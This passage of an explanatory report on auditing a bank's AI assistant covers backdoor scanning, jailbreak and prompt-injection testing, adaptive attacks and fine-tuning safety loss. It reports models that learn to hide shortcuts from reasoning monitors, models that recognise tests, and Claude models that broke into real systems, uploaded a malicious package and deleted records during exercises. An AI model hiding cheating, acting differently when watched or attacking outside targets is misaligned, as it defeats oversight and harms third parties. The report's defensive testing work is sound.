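A model can also go wrong without an attacker, a bad package or an altered file. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers often penalise shortcuts, such as rewriting a test so that a faulty program passes it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch misbehaviour. If developers also penalise reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

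Google measured this effect in a training run where the scoring had access to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and was not part of any production model's training.

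Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. The hashes and signatures could all have been correct, because the pipeline did exactly what its settings specified. The auditor therefore has to read the settings and find out what each score or penalty applied to. It also helps to keep samples from the beginning and end of the run and to check the solutions for shortcuts without relying on the model's account.

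Training may make a model's reasoning less informative even when the scoring program cannot see that reasoning. In small artificial tasks, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model when its final answer admitted a certain kind of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. The researchers call these results early and only suspect that the same would happen in realistic training. An auditor should at least list penalties on final answers among the settings that could have made the reasoning less informative.

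### Scanning for backdoors

A model with a valid signature or a matching hash can still contain a backdoor that was there before the supplier signed it. Scanners check the finished model for such backdoors.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has one of the better results, and it needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time.

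The detection rate is high enough to be useful. If an auditor initially put the chance of a backdoor like those in the test at 1%, a clean scan would lower it to about 0.12%. But the test covered backdoors whose trigger always produces the same text, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. A backdoor that makes the bank's assistant approve improper refunds would produce different text for each customer, and the supplier's model may be far larger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

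Scanners can also react to harmless differences in training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The original version of its test wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Their developers had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that experiment. The gap between backdoored models and the alarm threshold was narrower for two other model families, and for one of these the threshold was based on a single clean model. An auditor using such a scanner needs the bank's training settings to judge whether an alarm means anything.

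Other methods give the auditor a lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a certain marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment as most suspicious, although none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor could then try many other phrases about deployment.

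A bank can reasonably scan each new model and investigate every alarm. It should still require lineage records when a scan is clean, because they are the only way to check who could have planted a backdoor.

### Documentation that applies to one release

Developers usually publish a model with a model card, a document that describes the model's abilities and limits. When the bank fine-tunes the supplier's model, it could easily keep the supplier's card, including safety results from before the fine-tuning. To prevent this, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate safety card whose statements apply only to one release and one checkpoint. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations.

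A survey of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 found that almost all had a model card, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields. That figure may be too high, because it is based on a search for keywords as general as "capabilities" and "availability". Many cards included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but didn't describe any test.

Under their template, the bank could refer to the supplier's card for the April model but not copy it. The bank would add its own training to the model's history, mark which earlier statements still hold, and repeat at least the most important safety tests. This division makes sense because fine-tuning may change a measured refusal rate but not the fact that the supplier used a certain dataset.

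Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits as one remedy. They also acknowledge that extra disclosure costs money and can make the useful parts harder to find. Their rule depends on the checkpoint, so it would not catch a new system prompt or payment tool. The bank could extend the rule by listing the hashes of the weights, system prompt and tool settings on the card, and including the card in the signed manifest. The server could then refuse to start if the card doesn't match the configuration it is about to load.

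## Attack tests on the deployed system and why they must be repeated

To learn how the bank's model behaves when a hostile customer writes to it, the auditor has to attack the running assistant, or a faithful copy of it, and count how often the attacks succeed. Signatures and lineage records can only show that the bank is running the model it approved.

### Designing the test

The auditor starts with a threat model, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines as the assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. For the bank, the auditor might assume the attacker is a customer with an ordinary account who can send messages and upload PDFs but cannot see the system prompt. A contractor who can add files to the document index needs a separate test, because a filter on customer messages won't catch a planted document.

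*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of filters meant to stop jailbreaks, defines its threat model precisely. The attacker can only send messages and read the answers, does not know which defence is in place, and uses prompts that already circulate in public. A defence that fails this test is clearly weak, but one that passes may still fail against someone who designs prompts to beat it.

Next, the auditor lists the parts under test. At the bank these are the model, the system prompt, the filters on messages and answers, the document index, the connected tools and each tool's permissions. Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can arise from interactions between components, so testing the model alone may reveal little about the whole assistant. They surveyed 128 practitioners about what such audits need, and the only requirement respondents added to the list concerned external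 components and supply-chain dependencies.

Testing the defences separately can also reveal weaknesses that a test of the finished product would miss. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes tests of OpenAI's model with different safeguards switched on. Every version with the full production safeguards refused SecureBio's requests for help with evading biological screening. But an early version without the separate classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous content, rarely refused. Unlike earlier models, this one had no protection of its own on this task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

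The auditor should set the pass mark before the test, or the bank may be tempted to choose one that fits the result. The pass mark can differ between harms. The bank might accept the assistant giving an off-topic opinion in response to a few messages in a thousand, but accept no unauthorised refunds.

### What counts as a successful attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to bypass the developer's restrictions, usually to get harmful content. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user, for instance to steal private data or delete files. The bank's auditor would count a jailbreak as successful if the assistant explained how to disguise the source of stolen money, and an injection as successful if it followed an instruction in an uploaded PDF.

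Misuse of tools is easier to score. If the payment log shows a refund that the bank's rules forbid, the attack worked, whatever the assistant wrote to the customer. The auditor also has to decide whether an attack counts if the bank detects it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action happens before the defence's first alarm. This rule makes sense for refunds because an alarm is of limited use after the money has left.

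To test for data leakage, the auditor can put invented secrets in the system prompt and in test customers' records, then search the model's answers for them. The search should include translated and encoded versions, or the test will undercount leaks.

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many questions and trains a copy on the answers. No single answer is a success, so this attack needs a different measure. The auditor can measure how many questions an account can send before the bank's limits stop it, and how closely a copy trained on that many answers matches the assistant. The big developers also worry about this attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it strengthened its protections against such copying in its November models.

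A program can check a payment log, but deciding whether advice breaks a rule takes judgment. Auditors often give this job to another language model because a test may produce thousands of answers. Even a small error rate in the judge matters when successes are rare. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 1,000 messages will produce about ten false successes, nearly as many as the 12 successes in the bank's March test. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not just exploited a weakness in the scoring. People should also read a sample of the answers the judge marked as harmless, to estimate how many successes it missed.

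The report should give the threat model, the exact configuration, the number of attempts the testers made, the number of different attack ideas they tested, and the time and computing power they used. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a low attack success rate reflects a strong defence or a weak test.

### What a clean result allows

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, approximately 3/*n*. After 300 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

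| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Attacker's chance with 100 attempts at that rate | With 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 2% | 86% |

A reported rate of 0% therefore means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard task attacks targets it doesn't have permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but 30 runs without a violation would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, while 3,000 would lower that bound to about 0.1%. The bank's March result of 12 successes in 1,000 attempts is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.7%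 to 2.1%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in real tests they seldom are. An auditor may write ten attack ideas and have a program reword each of them 30 times. If all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts provide only as much information as ten, and the upper bound is about 26%. Usually they provide as much information as some number of independent attempts between ten and 300.

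Attackers also look for a message that works, then reuse or sell it, rather than picking at random from the auditor's set. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows why a low average error rate gives no protection against such attackers. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker, who gets an improper refund of $2,000 half the time. The bank then loses at least 10 cents per conversation on average, or $100,000 over a million conversations, however accurate its filter is with ordinary customers.

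### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An unchanged system needs retesting because attackers keep learning, both from published techniques and from the system's own responses. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods adjusted to each defence's design. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were mostly near zero.

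Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program generates prompts, scores the system's responses, and uses the most promising prompts to produce the next batch. The researchers ran versions based on reinforcement learning, on evolutionary search and on gradients, which are calculated from the model's weights and indicate how to change a prompt. They also held an online contest with more than 500 people.

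Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. With the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, attack success rates were as low as 1%. The evolutionary search raised the rate above 95% for both defences. Contest participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

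The experiment shows that a determined attacker can succeed more than 90% of the time against the same system that had a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test. It does not show how often a typical criminal would succeed, because the researchers deliberately assumed ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. The success rates are also not comparable across defences, because the researchers kept each defence's original test set-up.

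*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found smaller gaps when it compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest on the fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), an earlier evaluation by Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight defences it tested, with success rates above 50%.

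Checking answers with ordinary program code has held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. In more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The program code, which checked each answer before the user received it, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. By the 3/*n* rule, the leak rate could still be as high as 0.02%, and the rule assumes independent attacks, whereas these built on one another. The secrets were also planted in advance, and a program can search for a known password much more easily than it can recognise harmful advice.

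An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train models against prompt injection, tried a published attack program that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and could not improve. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. An auditor whose attack program finds nothing should first try it on an undefended copy of the assistant. If it fails there as well, the test provides no evidence about the defence.

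### Repeated automated testing

Because a program can generate the attacks, the bank can run them often. Running a fixed set each time gives comparable figures and can serve as a regression test after an update, but it adds little evidence about unknown attacks. If the bank ran the same 300 prompts every night for a year, it would make 109,500 attempts. Applying the 3/*n* rule to that total would give an upper bound of 0.003%, which would be misleading because the bank would have tried only 300 different prompts.

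Each run should therefore also include a search for new attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates this search for prompt injection by adapting existing attacks to the defence under test. Its success rate is sometimes lower than that of the fixed attacks, mostly on weak defences, because blunt commands work better there than its subtler messages. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the auditor should report the best result for each target across all the attacks tried.

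The bank should keep some of the successful prompts away from the people who train the model and write the filters. If developers train on every prompt in the test set, the score will improve even if the assistant has only learned those prompts. The training defences that Nasr and colleagues examined had this weakness, because the designers of those defences hoped that training on known attacks would also protect against new ones.

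Developers already repeat attack tests during a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separately on fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several turns, and prompt injections. OpenAI also required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. For GPT-6.2 in November 2026, the company found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests.

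SecureBio's testing for that release shows how quickly an outside tester can repeat a test. It received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and gave OpenAI its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. The bank's assistant is a much smaller system, so its auditor could probably retest a fix within days.

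### Vassilev's theorem

NIST announced in June 2026 that a mathematical proof supported a move from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and the first author of its catalogue of attacks. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May, extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem to AI. The theorem states that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements that it can't prove. NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters around a model) is robust against all adversarial prompts.

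Vassilev uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A policy forbids certain prompts, and a checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. By the theorem, for any checker there is a true statement about the forbidden prompts for which it accepts no proof. The statement is "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt and *n* is a large number.

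1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

2. Now write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt *x*, the program outputs *x* and stops.

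3. This program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.

4. If the program ever output a prompt *x*, a program shorter than *n* bits would have output *x*, and the statement about *x* would be false. But the checker accepts only true statements. It therefore never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt, although the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

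Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system.

### What the proof leaves open

The conclusion does not follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. Earlier in the paper, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement to check, that *x* is a prompt the policy deems unacceptable, but the proof never shows that any such statement is unprovable. By the paper's definition, the policy blocks every prompt *x* in the argument, so the proof does not produce any prompt that gets through.

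Another difficulty is that the program in step 2 has to go through every forbidden prompt up to a given length, so it must be able to tell forbidden prompts from permitted ones. A program that can do this is already a perfect filter for the policy, which cannot exist if the conclusion is true.

The claim as NIST words it also has a simple counterexample in a filter that blocks every prompt, which is finite and misses nothing. Such a filter would make the assistant useless, but to rule it out, any correct theorem has to require the filter to let acceptable prompts through, and Vassilev's proof doesn't use such a requirement.

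Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length and so have a finite number of possible prompts. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept the statement, but the theorem requires the statement to be true. In principle, a list of all forbidden prompts would be a perfect filter for such a system. Vassilev points out that nobody could compile or store one, but that is a practical limit and does not come from Gödel's theorem.

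Amer and colleagues prove a sounder result about exact filters, which block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. For a model that can output any text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether an output breaks it. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on writing programs that would do something harmful when run is not, and any filter that blocks all such programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones. The result does not imply that filters fail often in practice, and it does not rule out an exact filter if outputs have a maximum length.

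According to the same paper, a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it checks every action a system tries to take and can block it beforehand. The bank could have its payment software reject any refund above $50 that no employee has approved. No message to the assistant could then produce a larger refund without an employee's approval, as long as every refund goes through that software and the assistant can't issue approvals.

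*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that must approve an agent's programs before they run. If a program breaks a ban, running it will eventually prove this, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every safe program. The problem was rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, but certain for programs written to defeat the gatekeeper.

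Neither paper mentions Vassilev's in its discussion of earlier work, and nobody seems to have published a reply to the proof. Press coverage such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated NIST's interpretation.

Even a correct theorem of this type would not show that updating filters helps, because it would apply to the new filters too. Vassilev argues separately that new rules make attacks harder, because prompts that worked against the old policy may fail against the new one. This is plausible but does not follow from the theorem. The case for repeated testing rests on experiments such as those of Nasr and colleagues, which strongly support it. The evidence that updating filters after each discovery keeps attackers out is weaker. OpenAI closed the specific gap that SecureBio had found, but defences trained on known attacks have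 often failed against new ones.

NIST also recommends limiting the damage from successful attacks and recovering quickly, which the 63% figure alone justifies. NIST's stated goal is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. An auditor could measure progress by recording how many attempts or hours of work testers need for their first success before and after an update. In the experiment on extracting secrets, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 with their default safety settings leaked all their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but eventually did too.

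### Models that recognise a test

An attack test predicts how a model will behave in deployment only if the model behaves the same way during the test. Recent models often notice that they may be in a test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that the older model was already highly aware of evaluations and did not always say so.

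This last point makes the problem hard to measure. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised as many but mentioned it less often.

A model that suspects it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. It may refuse more than it would with real customers, which makes the attack success rate look too low, or it may take more risks because it assumes its actions have no real effects. The UK AI Security Institute encountered this problem in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). The model often reasoned about whether its surroundings were simulated and correctly pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation.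 The institute could not determine how much this contributed to the model's unauthorised attacks, but it still considered the behaviour concerning because the model frequently attacked while expressing substantial uncertainty about whether its targets were real.

The bank's auditor can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use, mixing attack messages with normal questions and giving them realistic names, spelling mistakes and account histories. The auditor can also ask the model to tell test conversations from real ones. If it does so reliably, the test results deserve less weight. Failure is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the tests, since it may recognise them without reporting it. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, noting that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability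 across settings".

### Keeping the test away from real systems

A test can itself cause a security incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. One outside partner had built all the exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards of the released versions.

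In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

Anthropic at first treated these as operational failures, because the models had described the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, always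 after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were right, Anthropic is cautious about using the lower figure to predict behaviour in real situations.

Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases and missed an incident from January. It came across that incident in August while collecting material for an outside investigation, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Its tests before release had not revealed the problem because none of them combined mixed signs about whether the setting was simulated or real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has now added such a test.

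Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that systems from OpenAI and Meta also broke into outside systems during testing. Such failures aren't always caused by a lack of isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

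The auditor should try to reach outside addresses from within the test environment before attacking the bank's assistant, and again during the test. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four cases stated which systems were in scope, so the auditor should list the permitted targets. The auditor should also make sure that no invented company shares its name with a real one. The test copy needs its own credentials and invented customers, and its refund tool must not move real money.

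These precautions can make it easier for the model to recognise a test, for example if the refund tool always returns the same confirmation number or every customer record has the same creation date. The auditor can have the test tool imitate the real one's delays, errors and varied replies while keeping it disconnected from the payment network.

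## What retraining and fine-tuning do to earlier findings

Once the bank installs the model it fine-tuned on the April chat logs, the March attack results no longer apply to the model in service. Fine-tuning on even harmless data can make a model refuse less, so the refusals seen in March may not carry over, although nobody has poisoned the logs and they contain only ordinary questions about cards and fees.

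### How harmless data weakens refusals

Near the end of a model's training, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests, for example by showing it good refusals or rewarding answers that people rate as safe. Later training can undo this behaviour. The finding dates to 2023, when Qi and colleagues showed that even harmless fine-tuning data can shift a model towards harmful output. Researchers have since proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate in the same model.

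*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews these explanations. One is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't help" will usually refuse, and one that begins with "First, open" will usually comply. If the bank fine-tunes on staff answers that all get straight to the point, the model may start its answers to harmful requests in the same way. Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights. Fine-tuning adjusts any weight that improves the answers to the new examples, even if refusals depend on it.

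Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss as catastrophic forgetting. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals, and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. The attack success rate was 66.0% after fine-tuning on school maths problems, 46.4% after programming tasks and 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative. When they also trained the model to reproduce its original outputs on some of the safety examples, equal to 5% of the new dataset, the rate stayed below 1% for all three tasks. This fits the forgetting explanation, although extra refusal examples would probably counteract the other mechanisms too.

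A 2024 study by He and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples reduced safety when the examples were selected because their internal activations or training updates resembled those of harmful ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that harmless examples can teach a model to stop refusing if the model would initially have refused to answer them. Ordinary harmless data had little effect in their tests. The bank might collect such initially refused examples when it corrects an assistant that refuses too much, for instance when customers ask how card fraud works.

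Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tracked how weights change during fine-tuning. They trained copies of a model on harmful answers and called the resulting change in the weights a "danger direction". Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far its weights moved in that direction. Early in training the weights moved quickly, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. Apparently a model's weights can move some distance in that direction before its refusals fail, though the safety score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell more evenly on one of two datasets. If successive retraining runs add up in the same way, which the study did not test, a model's refusals could survive several small updates and then fail after another small one.

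### Medical fine-tunes with opposite results

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) shows how widely the outcome can vary. The researchers compiled 1,100 dangerous medical questions in ten categories, including covert poisoning, overdoses and drug interactions. Language models drafted the questions, and people with a medical background removed or rewrote the poor ones. About 40% imitate a professional request, such as one for a toxicology report.

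The unsafe response rate is the share of questions that a model answers with any unsafe medical content, even if the answer is partial or hedged. The stricter actionable harm rate counts only answers that give concrete, step-by-step guidance. GPT-5-mini labeled the answers, and its labels for unsafe content matched human labels in 91% of a 200-question sample.

| Model | Starting model, as the study lists it | Unsafe response rate |
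|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before safety training | none | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.8% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% |

UltraMedical's actionable harm rate was 47.5%, compared with 1.5% for the Instruct model. Judging errors could explain some of the gap between 1.6% and 4.8%, but not a rate of 61.2%.

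The UltraMedical figure is hard to interpret without knowing which model its developers started from. The version of Llama without safety training scored 59.7%, almost the same as UltraMedical. If the developers started from that version rather than the Instruct model the study lists, fine-tuning would have removed almost no safety behaviour, because there was little to remove. An auditor would need the lineage records to find out. Aloe-Beta is also hard to classify. It is much safer than its listed starting model, and Li and colleagues attribute this to safety examples in its medical training data. But it is far less safe than the Instruct model a hospital could have used instead.

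In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. The violation rate is the share of responses that GPT-5.4 judged to breach at least one of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. They compared 14 medical fine-tunes with their general-purpose counterparts.

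Seven of the 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models and the smaller MedGemma model were less safe than their counterparts, while the larger MedGemma model was safer. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found.

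One possible reason is that the general Llama models had little safety to lose in this setting. All 17 Llama models in the robot study had violation rates above 60%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the medical questions. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that refusals may weaken when a model has to output structured commands instead of prose. The bank's assistant writes to customers and sends commands to the refund tool, so an auditor has to test both kinds of output after an update.

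### Why the type of data is a poor predictor

Medical training data made some models safer and others less safe, so the risk is hard to judge from the fact that a dataset is medical. Even the same dataset can have very different effects. Fine-tuning on maths problems from GSM8K, a public collection, took the Llama-2 model to an attack success rate of 66.0%. When researchers at the National Research Council Canada fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, its rate of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. Both teams used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers, but their test questions, training settings and starting models differed.

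Different parts of one dataset can also carry different risks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored each example in Dolly, a general instruction dataset, by whether one training step on it would move the weights more towards danger or towards safety. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sets of 1,000 examples, from the highest scores to the lowest. The attack success rate was 79.8% after training on the riskiest set and 4.7% after training on the least risky, although both sets contained only harmless examples.

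The bank could use such scores to decide which chat logs to leave out, but it would still need to test the updated model. When the researchers ranked examples with Qwen3-8B and applied the ranking to the Llama model, the sets ranked as riskier still produced higher attack success rates, but even the least risky set produced a rate of 28.0%. A rule that exempts an update from testing because the new data is "only customer service" therefore has no good basis.

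### What can go wrong when measuring a fine-tuned model

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that many measurements of safety loss are unreliable. They fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets with several training settings. After each of five passes through the data, they asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions drawn from four test sets.

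Some of the fine-tuned models no longer gave coherent answers. Two datasets required only a letter or a yes-or-no answer, and models trained on them often answered safety questions the same way. Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. Qwen3-8B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after it was trained on multiple-choice science questions, but Llama Guard's errors probably explain much of that increase.

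Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety, because high perplexity can mean the answers are incoherent. They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the model's task. A model that answers only with letters can still do harm if someone asks it to choose the best of four ways to hurt a person. Other researchers have found that multiple-choice wording can bypass refusals.

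The choice of judge can change an audit's result even when the model's answers make sense. Llama Guard flags harmful content, while the judge supplied with SORRY-Bench, one of the four test sets, checks whether the model complied with the request. A model can comply safely, for instance by explaining the risks without giving instructions. When the smallest Llama model was trained on general instructions, its rate of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes while its compliance rate rose. An auditor would therefore have reported an improvement using Llama Guard and a decline using the SORRY-Bench judge.

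Conclusions also depended on the test questions and on when the model was tested. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of questions with clearly harmful intent. Harm generally increased during the first two training passes and then declined, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended up close to their original levels of harm. A test of an early checkpoint would therefore have misrepresented the final model.

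Given these objections, a single percentage from a single judge is weak evidence of safety loss, especially if someone else measured the old model differently, though the loss may still be real. The bank's auditor should choose the questions, the judge and the settings before the update and use the same ones for both versions.

### A regression test with paired prompts

In a paired regression test, the auditor sends the same prompts to the old and the new model and compares the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the bank uses a harder set of 1,000 attacks than it did in March, with these results:

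| | Succeeds on the new model | Fails on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds on the old model** | 100 | 12 |
| **Fails on the old model** | 30 | 858 |

The attack success rate has risen from 11.2% to 13.0%. Of the 1,000 attacks, 958 had the same result on both models. The change comes entirely from the other 42, of which 30 succeeded only on the new model and 12 only on the old one.

If the update had made no difference overall, each of these 42 attacks would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like 42 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With *b* attacks that succeed only on the new model and *c* only on the old, the statistic is

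(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324/42 ≈ 7.7.

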